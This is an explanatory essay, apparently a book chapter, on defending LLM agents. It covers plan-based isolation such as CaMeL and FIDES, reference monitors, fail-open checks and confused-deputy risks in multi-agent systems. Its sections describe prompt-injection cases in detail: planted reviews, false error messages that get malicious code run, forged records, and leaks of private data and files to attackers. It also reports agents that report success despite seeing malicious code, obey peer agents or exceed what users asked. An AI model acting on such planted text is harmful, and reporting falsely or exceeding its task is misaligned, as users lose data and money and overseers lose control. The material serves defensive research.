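In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object to the usual way of measuring how much these defenses reduce an agent's usefulness. Many products already ask a person to approve each consequential action, so they argue that a fair comparison would count the tasks each agent can finish without such approval. By that measure, an ordinary agent using o3-mini completed 24% of AgentDojo tasks, FIDES completed 50%, and PRUDENTIA, their successor to FIDES, completed 59%. PRUDENTIA gives the model the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning.

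This argument is good for any business that would otherwise require approvals, but weaker for one that lets its agents act alone. The researchers also assume that people approve every legitimate action and stop every attack. On WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack and needed no approvals. But WASP's two ordinary tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, never require the agent to read what other users wrote.

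### What a fixed plan leaves open

CaMeL's guarantee about steps is called control-flow integrity. The trusted plan determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Untrusted data can still determine which planned branch the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) use the term "branch steering" for attacks that exploit this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The shop's automatic refund for 50 reported leaks would be vulnerable to such an attack.

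Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The adapted design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on the OSWorld benchmark. Plans for these agents have to provide for pop-ups, failed clicks and pages that look different from what the model expected, and they averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo. Every added branch gives an attacker another path to steer the agent onto. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent followed its plan for dismissing such notices and ended up on the attacker's website. Policies on tool calls do little to prevent this, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) likewise concludes that trusted planning alone is not enough, and proposes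 further constraints on each branch.

A plan can also be so broad that fixing it in advance gives no protection. In one banking task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on this task, its privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. With policies off, an attacker who controlled the file could pick any tool without departing from the plan.

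The guarantees about secrets vary in strength. FIDES stops secret data from being copied directly to places where the wrong people could read it, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something from the choice. Garby and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for LLMbda, their programming language for agents, and checked the proof by computer. In LLMbda, secret inputs cannot affect the probabilities of public outputs, except by stopping the program from finishing. CaMeL has no such proof, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its labelling. If a program changes a variable only when some secret condition holds, CaMeL updates the variable's label only when the change takes place. An unchanged value therefore keeps its public label, even though it reveals that the condition was false.

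These guarantees don't ensure that the data is true. A quarantined model can return a wrong date in the correct format, and a hostile email can cause it to produce an empty summary. CaMeL and FIDES also treat the user as trusted, so neither prevents a customer from getting a refund by lying about the kettle.

### How relabelling reopens the boundary

Some useful tasks are impossible unless someone decides to trust a piece of untrusted data. Relabelling it as trusted is called endorsement. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email that lists ten jobs for the agent. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, the user must approve all ten resulting actions. If the user endorses the email first, one approval is enough because it covers the whole text. That approval would also cover an eleventh job added by an attacker.

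Garby and colleagues measured the benefit and risk of endorsement with RANDORI, an agent written in LLMbda, whose model may write endorsements into its plan before it sees any outside data. With GPT-5.2 and enforcement on, RANDORI completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, RANDORI blocked that attack but could not pay legitimate bills this way either.

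An agent can also endorse data by accident when it passes work to another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL without policies. An orchestrator was to get job applicants' details from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague. The researchers planted an instruction in the database, but it did not change the orchestrator's or the database agent's plan because neither agent's privileged model received the data. However, the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions. That agent sent the summary to the colleague and then emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

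The researchers call this boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction for the receiving model to read and a set of variables that it doesn't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, with 949 attacked runs per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in each agent relied on boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered completion by an average of only 3.2 points more than ordinary CaMeL did.

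Attack success rates varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. Without any CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, so the defence had few attacks left to stop on the two strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL also inherits the labelling gap that Garby and colleagues found, so a value that depends on untrusted data only through a branch the program did not take could still be labelled as trusted and enter another agent's instructions.

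## Policy enforcement and the ways it fails

CaMeL, FIDES and the shop's gateway all depend on a component that refuses forbidden requests. If a request can bypass that component, or if nothing acts on its refusal, the boundary is not enforced. Computer scientists were already working on this problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer.

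### The reference monitor

The Air Force asked a panel of specialists to plan the research. Earlier defences had kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel had to assume an attacker with a legitimate account who could write and run programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents the panel's proposal, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. In the shop, the list would let the gateway read the order database and give the orchestrator no access to it.

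Anderson sets three requirements for the monitor. First, the system must always invoke it. If the owner exempts a program from this requirement, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two. Second, the monitor must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can change its checks can get around them. Third, it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

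Commercial systems of the time fell short. Under the GCOS III operating system, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the system suspended that check while most of its own code ran, including when it read or wrote files for a user's program. If the whole operating system counted as the monitor, it was far too big to test completely, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. It was also not tamper-proof, since testers had broken into it several times.

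In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder define *complete mediation* as the rule that every access must be checked. They apply it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also recommend *fail-safe defaults*, where a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks someone who should have access, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets in someone who should be blocked and may go unnoticed. Levchenko, in *Principles* (2017), was still teaching from the page that sets out both ideas.

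### Rules in prompts and rules in code

The policy decision point and the policy enforcement point can be separate programs. A company might run one rules service for twenty gateways, in which case a correct decision has no effect unless the gateway enforces it. The decision point may also be a language model that judges whether a tool call looks safe. Nobody can test such a model completely, so it cannot meet Anderson's size requirement, but ordinary code can still enforce its decisions.

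A rule that exists only in a prompt has no enforcement point. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular open-source agent systems and found 496 call sites, places where a program calls a language model and acts on its reply. It distinguishes three strengths of rule. If the shop wrote "never refund more than $500" only in the orchestrator's prompt, the rule would be prompt-only and would fail whenever the model made a mistake or an injected instruction overrode it. If the gateway compared the amount with the limit, the rule would be code-checked and would fail only if the check had a bug. For the review reader, the rule is capability-bound, because the reader has no tools and cannot make a refund of any size.

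Of the rules that applied to the prompt itself, 67% were prompt-only. Across all the systems, developers relied on the model to follow 268 rules that code could have checked, such as a limit on the length of a list.

Weng and colleagues looked for missing rules by having one AI agent describe the purpose of each call without mentioning the existing checks. A second agent, which never saw the code, derived the rules that purpose required. Other agents extracted the rules in the code and compared the two sets, and human reviewers checked the results. Only a quarter of the rules that called for a capability limit had one. Another 40% had a code check instead, and 8% had only a prompt. These figures are approximate because other analysts might have derived somewhat different rules.

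### The chance of stopping a harmful action

Several things have to go right before a check stops a harmful action. The action has to reach the check, the check has to recognise it as harmful, and something has to carry out the verdict. If m, d and e are the chances of these three events, each given that the previous one has happened, then

P(stopped) = m × d × e

*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) separates detecting an attack (d) from acting on the warning (e), on the grounds that researchers usually report only the combined result. In that result, a system that detects 90% of attacks but never acts on the warnings looks the same as one that detects nothing. Adding m accounts for the actions that the check never receives.

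Suppose 90% of harmful actions reach the shop's gateway, the gateway recognises 95% of those, and the rest of the system carries out half of its refusals:

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.43

A check that is 95% accurate thus stops fewer than half of the harmful actions. A perfect detector would raise the figure only to 45%, whereas carrying out every refusal would raise it to 86%. Wang likewise argues that the benefit of a more accurate detector is proportional to the share of refusals carried out, so the owner gains almost nothing from spending on one if that share is near zero.

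The formula averages over some mix of actions, but an attacker doesn't have to keep to that mix. Someone who discovers an unchecked path can use it every time, which makes m zero for their actions. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If three attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all of them is 0.43³, or about 8%. But an action that isn't stopped may still fail for other reasons, so 1 − m × d × e overstates how often attacks succeed.

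### A path that avoids the check

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured something close to m. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool, a program the agent starts, or a direct connection to the internet. They also listed eight arrangements of checks, from no checks to a check in the operating system's kernel.

By their analysis, five of the 15 paths avoid every check placed above the kernel:

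- file and network operations that the agent's own software performs directly
- requests that a helper program on the same computer carries out or passes on
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler
- background programs that keep running after the tool call has ended
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent

Toyoda and colleagues then tested the arrangements with real products. They replayed the same 15 actions each time, without a model, and compared each product's log with a kernel sensor's record. Before each run they confirmed that the check blocked a forbidden test action, so that they wouldn't mistake a check that had not started for one the agent had bypassed.

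One arrangement, which combined the agent's own permission check with a Microsoft gateway, checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections, took effect unchecked. The arrangement therefore checked 7 of the 15 actions, giving an m of 0.47.

A check in the kernel could in principle cover at least 13 of the 15 paths. ActPlane, the kernel product that Toyoda and colleagues tested, also checked seven actions and missed eight (all seven tool calls and one network message), because a kernel check covers only the events that its developers have connected it to. The two arrangements would have covered 14 of the 15 actions between them, although the researchers did not run them together. A kernel check can read a file name or a network address but not the tool or the session behind the request, so it couldn't apply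 the shop's refund limit.

The 15 actions exercised only four of the 15 paths and are a test set rather than a sample of what agents usually do, so 0.47 isn't a sound estimate for another platform. The comparison is better evidence that a complete log of tool calls can omit much of what an agent does.

A policy check can't stop an action that happens before it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, the program read a project's settings at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so an attacker who had written those settings could make it run a command. Anthropic changed the program to read a project's settings only after the user accepts.

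*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a flaw of this kind as a race in which the action happens before the check. It seems more accurate to call it a failure of complete mediation, because the user had not yet made any decision that could go out of date, and Saltzer and Schroeder said that complete mediation also applies during start-up.

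### Failing open

A policy check can break, for example when a rules service times out or a model returns something the program cannot interpret. A check that fails open then allows the request, and one that fails closed refuses it.

Weng and colleagues found 130 cases in which a program's code permitted what the call site's rules should have forbidden. Fail-open handling caused 57 of them, or 44%. One was in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which has an optional check that uses a model to judge whether a tool call complies with a security policy. The model can return a decision to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model fails, the code treats the call as approved. Two later safeguards would refuse the call if the check reported an error, but the check reports an ordinary approval instead.

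STORM, a system that researches and writes articles, asks a model to reply "Yes." or "No." to whether a topic is appropriate. Its code checks only whether the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic if the model's refusal begins any other way.

The 44% figure describes how developers write code and is weak evidence of how often attackers benefit. The researchers found 146 fail-open gaps in total, including less serious ones, but correcting the error would have made a workable attack harder in only one of them.

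When a gateway fails closed, every fault in the check also stops legitimate work. If the shop's rules service went down for an hour, customers would wait an hour for their refunds. But if the gateway failed open, anyone who could overload the rules service could get refunds without a check. The shop can reasonably fail closed for payments and customer records and fail open for something harmless, such as showing public reviews.

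### A change between check and action

A verdict can be correct when the check makes it and wrong by the time the action happens. Suppose a customer sends the same $39 refund request twice. The gateway looks up the order, finds that the shop has not refunded it, and approves the first request. It then checks the second request before the first payment has gone through, so it still finds no refund and approves that request too. Both verdicts follow the rules, but the shop refunds $78 for a $39 purchase.

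Programs that save time by reusing stored permission decisions have a similar problem. Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism about this practice because someone must update the stored decision whenever a person's authority changes. The supplier's component in the Australian Signals Directorate's example broke this rule by checking permissions only at start-up.

Agents provide many opportunities for such changes because their tasks are long and their tools are often outside the owner's control. Anthropic points out that a user can inspect a tool installed on their own computer and keep it at the same version, but the operator of a remote tool can change how it works at any time after the user approves it. A permission can also outlast its purpose. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that addresses this by issuing a temporary permission for each part of a task and withdrawing it when that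 part is finished.

### A check on the wrong attribute

In other cases the check runs at the right time and applies its rule correctly, but the rule tests the wrong fact. Anthropic's desktop assistant Cowork could connect only to approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher found that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and sent the user's other files to that account. The network check let the files through because Anthropic's address was on its list, and it did not check whose Anthropic account would receive them.

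Anthropic now uses a check that admits only requests carrying the session token it issued to that copy of Cowork. It also draws the broader lesson that approving an address grants access to every function available there.

Checks on file names can fail in a similar way. A shortcut inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so a check that examines only the shortcut's location will approve a file it should refuse. The program must find where the shortcut leads before it applies the rule.

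Lists of forbidden commands have the same weakness on a larger scale. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 such lists for coding agents failed to block other commands with the same effect as the forbidden ones.

Many checks of a model's replies also test the wrong thing. In the systems that Weng and colleagues examined, 82% of call sites had code checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% satisfied all the rules they needed. Programs often checked a reply's format but much less often checked whether its content was acceptable. For example, JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, asked a model to choose from a list of candidate tools. In all five runs, without any attack, the list was empty, but the model named a tool anyway and the program accepted it because a tool of that name existed elsewhere in the system.

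### A verdict nobody enforces

Weng and colleagues also tested Skyvern, an agent that operates websites. Its policy engine refused a forbidden click in every run, but the code that performs the clicks never read the decision.

Wang studied this failure in agents that write a plan, criticise it and revise it before acting. Developers introduced the self-criticism step to improve the work, so the surrounding programs generally treat its warnings as advice for the next draft. Wang inserted a harmful step into the plan, reinserted it after each revision, and compared two settings that used the same critic. The program recorded safety warnings and continued when enforcement was off, but any warning stopped the task when enforcement was on.

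Attacks succeeded in 48.3% of runs with enforcement off and 10.8% with it on. These figures include some less capable open models. On the five commercial models that Wang tested separately, success rates ranged from 26.4% to 58.0% with enforcement off and were at most 2.0% with it on. The program wrongly stopped only 4 of 250 harmless tasks (1.6%).

This is strong evidence that acting on existing warnings can matter more than improving them, but Wang's larger claim, that e is close to zero by default in all five agent frameworks examined, needs some qualification. Even with enforcement off, some attacks did not succeed. Wang attributes this to agents that stopped or abandoned the task on their own, but some attacks may have failed without being stopped. For two of the frameworks, AutoGen and LangChain, Wang read the code and simulated their behaviour instead of running them.

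The attacker in these tests could write directly into the agent's plan, which few outsiders can do. When the harmful instruction came through a tool's output instead, as a planted review would, it succeeded in 1.8% of runs without enforcement and 0.9% with it. The shop would therefore gain much less from this repair than you would expect from the headline figures.

Enforcement also depends on a verdict the program can read. On tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks on Grok-4 still succeeded 47.3% of the time with enforcement on, down from 76.8%. The model's criticisms rarely contained a warning in the required format, so the program went ahead, which is another way of failing open. Wang trained a small model to decide from the wording of an ambiguous criticism whether to stop. On artificial examples, it reduced attack success from 15.0% with keyword rules to 0.71%. But when a criticism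 didn't make clear which part of the plan it applied to, the small model also stopped every harmless task.

A stop command that halts one agent while others continue in parallel lowers e in the same way.

### A compromised policy store

The policy store holds the rules that the decision point applies, so someone who can edit it doesn't need to attack the gateway. If an intruder raised the shop's refund limit from $500 to $50,000, the gateway would still receive every request and enforce every decision, but it would allow a $20,000 refund and log it as an ordinary approval.

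Researchers have paid little attention to attacks on the rules themselves or on the software that enforces them. Rashidi reports that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes that whoever writes the rules is honest. One of them, the Open Agent Passport, cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, but its designers also assumed that nobody had compromised the enforcement software. The result suggests that strict rules work while they are intact, but they would not stop an attacker who could rewrite them.

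Anderson's tamper-proofing requirement therefore has to cover the rules as well as the program that applies them. Claude Code's start-up flaw was partly a failure to protect the rules, since the settings arrived in the same folder as code the user had not yet decided to trust. An agent that can write to its own permission file creates a similar problem without an outsider's help.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, is a partial remedy. They recommend mechanisms that need two keys, held by different people, so that one accident or deception is not enough to defeat them. The shop could require two members of staff to approve any change to the refund limit. The second person would also catch some honest mistakes, which an enforcement point cannot detect because it applies whatever rule it receives, but urgent corrections would have to wait for that person's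 approval.

### The human approver

When an agent has to ask a person before it acts, that person is the enforcement point. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the program could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change them, run commands or use the network. Within weeks the company noticed approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests pay less attention to each one. Users approved about 93% of requests, according to the company's records.

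If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve the same share, so the approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Measuring d for human approvers requires knowing how often they approve harmful requests. Anthropic doesn't report that, and 0.07 would be a poor estimate of d. Its conclusion that attention declines is still plausible, and it fits with the company's decision to reduce the number of questions.

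Programmers can usually tell what a command will do, but many of the office workers who use Cowork cannot. Anthropic therefore gave Cowork a fixed boundary instead of relying on users to judge commands.

Anthropic has also tried to reduce how often Claude Code's users must approve actions. A sandbox that lets the agent work freely inside the project folder, with the network off by default, cut approval requests by 84%. A later feature, auto mode, uses a model to approve or refuse actions in the user's place. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user asked for. In a session with 1,000 harmless commands and 10 overeager ones, it would wrongly block about four and let about two through. Anthropic recommends using auto mode with a sandbox, not instead of one.

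Experienced users turn on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. This may be a sensible use of their attention when they can undo a mistake, as programmers often can. It would work less well for the shop, because a refund would already have left the account by the time anyone interrupted.

### Repairs and their costs

Most of these failures have a known fix. The table shows which factor each failure mainly lowers and what the owner gives up to restore that factor.

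| Failure | Factor | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A path avoids the check | m | Block the path, or add a check in the kernel | Lost functions, or a check that knows little about the request |
| The check fails open | d | Refuse on any error | Faults stop legitimate work |
| Something changes after the check | m | Check and act in one step, and let permissions expire | Delay and more frequent checks |
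| The check tests the wrong attribute | d | Test the account, the actual file or the effect | A larger check that is harder to verify |
| Nobody enforces the verdict | e | Stop the task on any warning | Some harmless tasks stop too |
| Someone alters the rules | d | Require two people to approve changes | Slower corrections |

Fixing the code often takes little work. Weng and colleagues reproduced 38 flaws in tests across 19 systems and wrote a patch for each. The patches ranged from 1 to 366 lines, and they stopped the original failure in all 38 cases and a variation of it in 35. The patched systems passed all the existing software tests that the researchers could run, so the patches don't seem to have broken much. Labels that warned the model about untrusted text were less dependable. The researchers tried them on three flaws. The label removed the harmful effect in one case and made no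 difference in another, and the third had no harmful effect to remove.

The patches completely closed only 23 of the 38 flaws. Closing some of the other 15 would have required judging meaning, which a fixed rule can't do, and others depended on a sandbox without a firm boundary. In such cases the owner may have to remove the ability. If the shop's assistant couldn't issue refunds, no planted review could trigger one, but every customer with a leaking kettle would have to wait for staff.

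## How an orchestrator's failure spreads to what it directs

The online shop's orchestrator holds no passwords, but it can use the authority of the components it directs by asking them to read an order record or pay a refund. Those components check that a request comes from the orchestrator, has the right format and stays within the rules. A request from a hijacked orchestrator can pass all of these checks.

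An orchestrator can also combine powers that its owner deliberately separated. Suppose one agent can read private records but cannot send anything outside the company, while another can send email but cannot read the records. An attacker who controls only one of these agents gains little, but one who controls the orchestrator can have the first agent fetch the records and the second email them out.

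Four kinds of orchestrator failure can spread to what it directs. Text from outside can redirect the orchestrator. The orchestrator can accept output from the wrong sub-agent (an agent that does jobs for it). It can pass on a request without the identity of the user who made it, so services act on the orchestrator's authority instead of the user's. An intruder can also break into the server the orchestrator runs on.

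### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, had permission to write in a system directory to save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

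A confused deputy is a component that someone leads into using its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and its user's, and no way to indicate which one it meant to use for a given file. The shop has the same arrangement:

| At Tymshare | In the online shop |
|---|---|
| The user who named the billing file | A customer, or the author of a planted review |
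| The compiler | The orchestrator, with the gateway that carries out its requests |
| The file name | The order number and amount in a request |
| The user's own authority | The customer's right to a refund on their own orders |
| The compiler's permission for the system directory | The gateway's credential, which is valid for any order |
| The operating system | The refund service, which checks only the credential |
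| The billing file | Another customer's order, or the shop's money |

The comparison is imperfect in two ways. Tymshare's user ran the compiler, but the author of a review may never have used the shop's assistant. The compiler also did exactly what its code specified, while a model can choose a wrong order number even when no one has tried to mislead it.

Hardy considered having the compiler reject a list of sensitive file names, but somebody would have to update the list whenever a new file appeared, and some users had a legitimate reason to write in that directory. Tymshare instead let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred a *capability*, a token that both identifies one resource and grants permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the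 billing file would have no capability for it to give.

With capabilities, the orchestrator could not refund an order just by writing its number. They would help less if the orchestrator legitimately held one capability to read records and another to send email, because a planted instruction could cause it to use the two together.

### Outside text redirects the orchestrator

An orchestrator chooses its next step partly from status reports on whether a sub-agent has finished, failed or needs something. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) exploited these reports by planting a false error message in a web page or file, along with directions for getting around the supposed error. The sub-agent that read the message passed it on as its own report, and the system then had another agent run the attackers' program.

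The paper tests three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with four OpenAI and Google models from 2024. In the main test, which began with a malicious web page, it reports average attack success rates of 45% to 64%. For four of the five arrangements, these averages are lower than the simple means of the paper's own figures for each model. The simple means range from 48.5% to 76.5%. Individual results varied far more, from 2% for MetaGPT with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 100% for one AutoGen arrangement with GPT-4o-mini. In that arrangement the agents take turns in a fixed order, so the attack doesn't require a model that chooses which agent goes next, only agents that act on what others have reported.

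Training a model to refuse harmful requests gave little protection. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it outright, but attacks using false error messages succeeded in 58% to 90% of runs with the same model. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent identified the program as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but then reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then ordered the coding agent to run the program.

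Triedman and colleagues distinguish this attack from prompt injection, partly because three older injection templates almost never worked on the same systems. The attack still fits the usual definition of prompt injection, but its text imitates the system's own coordination messages.

All four models are now out of date, and later studies have tested related attacks without repeating this one exactly. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injections passed between agents succeeded 31% of the time in a six-agent system, and that those spreading through the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a lower average, 12.9%, without CaMeL.

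Better models have not removed every weakness of dividing work among agents. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) gave single agents and teams of agents the same tasks, models and tools. They planted web content that led the agents in a team to keep handing a task to one another until the system stopped being useful. The content had no effect on single agents, but against teams it succeeded 80% of the time on average with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack and detected it in 92% of runs. Warnings in the prompt cut one model's failure rate from 100% to 8% but helped the others only modestly. Because this attack wastes time and money but steals nothing, it is weaker evidence of serious harm than the earlier code-execution results.

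### The orchestrator trusts the wrong sub-agent

An orchestrator that consults several sub-agents has to decide which to believe. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, studied this with 1,890 tasks, such as freeing disk space with a cleaning tool that deletes too much. In each task, one of four sub-agents ignores the danger or pursues a harmful goal, and the other three serve the user. The researchers collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrator models with one of three agent programs.

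When another sub-agent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky one's answer in 72.0% of cases, averaged across the systems, with a range from 48.0% in the best system to 100% in the worst. But the researchers classed only 760 runs, fewer than 3% of the total, as ones in which the risky sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction. Even when orchestrators had to consult all four sub-agents, 48.8% of tasks produced no contradicting evidence.

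Labels influenced which sub-agents the orchestrator consulted. When truthful labels showed which sub-agents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, it obtained the risky answer in 25.9% of tasks, compared with 74.6% when the labels were reversed. In the examples that Mao and colleagues give, the models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not account for the whole increase. The effect on the system's final action was smaller, with the risky answer determining that action in 18.1% of tasks under truthful labels and 25.3% under reversed labels.

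Proving that the labels were genuine did not help. In tests with one orchestrator model, scores for final harm rose under all three agent programs, although by only 0.2 points in one. A certificate can show which model wrote an answer, but not whether the answer is right. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, but final harm still rose slightly under two of the three programs.

A sub-agent with no harmful goal can also mislead an orchestrator, by believing a forgery and leaving the warning signs out of its report. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged records among genuine ones and asked two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, questions about 180 invented facts. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a catalogue entry that every genuine record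 had. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 180.

| Test | Orchestrator reads the files itself | Weaker model reads them alone | Orchestrator relies on the weaker model | Orchestrator relies on an equally strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a forged expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, a forged expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

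The weaker model caused the errors, since delegating to an equally strong one did almost no harm. In the test with five forged documents, Claude Code's orchestrator mentioned the missing catalogue entry in all 180 runs when it read the files itself. The weaker model's reports included that clue in only 96 runs.

Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. That is slightly too strong, because the orchestrator gave far fewer wrong answers than the weaker model in the five-document test. The result also depends on the forgeries having flaws that a strong model can spot. When the researchers removed both flaws from another type of forgery, Claude Code's orchestrator gave the wrong answer 175 times out of 180 without delegating anything.

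In a simulated chain of agents, five strong models repeated a deceived worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. They made no errors in 780 runs when they also received the original record. But giving them the record conflicts with the rule that untrusted text should stay away from any model with authority. To follow this rule and still check reports against their sources, the shop could have a separate model with no tools compare the two and return only "supported" or "unsupported".

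A sub-agent can also trust another agent too much and obey a request it should refuse. In an experiment in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a malicious program when a peer agent asked it to, without any injected text. An attacker who has taken control of the orchestrator may therefore not need to deceive each agent below it separately.

### Services lose track of the user

The shop's gateway tracks which customer is signed in, but it reads the order database with its own credential, so the database can verify only that a request came from the gateway, not which customer it is for. If a bug in the gateway let through a request for someone else's order, the database would return the order.

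The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) describes a consumer's agent that was trying to book a gym class in August 2026 and cancelled a stranger's reservation. The agent had legitimate access to the cancellation function, but the gym's booking software didn't check whose reservation it was cancelling. A sandbox would not have helped, because the agent never left the systems it was allowed to use.

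Passing the user's identity to every service would have prevented that cancellation, provided the gym's software checked it, but it doesn't prevent every misuse. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a database agent could read a private table of employees' social security numbers only when a privileged user was asking. The attacker lacked that privilege but could write to a public table. When a privileged user later asked a harmless question, such as which department Mark worked in, the database agent read the attacker's text and fetched the private numbers. The orchestrator then had a notification agent email them to the attacker. The access check worked correctly throughout, because the privileged user was entitled to see the numbers.

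GPT-4.1-mini leaked the data about once in every 4 to 9 queries, depending on the database's size and how much the attacker knew about it. GPT-4.1 leaked it once in every 17 to 56. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked it in the main test, but when it directed sub-agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack in every 6 to 16 succeeded. The weaker database agent had paraphrased the instruction in a way that hid its purpose, much as Wang and Mannby's sub-agents dropped the signs of forgery. Naik and colleagues point out that a rate of one in 500 could still expose a 100-person company within five days, which assumes about one query per person per day.

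Separating data from instructions inside each agent can stop this attack at its first step. Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the attack with CaMeL and GPT-5.2, and it failed in all five trials, though that is a small sample.

### Intruders break into the orchestration software

Orchestration software can have the same bugs as any other server software, and an intruder who exploits one doesn't need to fool a model. In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building agent workflows, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. The flaw let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. Workflows need keys for the models, databases and other services they connect, so an intruder on the server could use those keys to reach the same services. CISA's entry does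 not list what the intruders took.

Ray, which distributes AI work across many computers, accepted jobs without a login because Anyscale, the company that maintains it, expected owners to run it inside a trusted network. Ray's trust zone therefore depended entirely on that network, and some owners removed it by leaving their servers open to the internet. The security company Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had been exploiting such servers for months, and that the servers held database passwords and keys for outside services such as OpenAI, Slack and Stripe.

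The shop limits this kind of damage by keeping its credentials out of the orchestrator, so the gateway's refund limit would still apply to an intruder on the orchestrator's server.

### Authority for one user and one task

One remedy is to give the orchestrator permission for a particular task instead of general access to a service. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) proposes binding every action to a principal (the person or agent on whose authority it happens), an action, a resource and a condition. For the kettle, the permission might look like this:

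| Part | Value | Misuse that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The signed-in customer | Acting for someone else |
| Action | Refund | Reading or changing records |
| Resource | The kettle order | Refunding another order |
| Condition | Up to $39, once, within ten minutes | Larger, repeated or late payments |

This comes close to Hardy's capability. The refund service should check all four parts itself, so that a faulty gateway cannot bypass them. The permission should also come from something the customer did, such as pressing a refund button on the shop's website. If the orchestrator could obtain permissions on request, a planted review could still cause it to request one.

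Such a permission would have blocked the attack by Naik and colleagues where the ordinary access check failed. The privileged user was entitled to see everyone's social security number, but answering a question about Mark's department requires permission to read only one field about one person.

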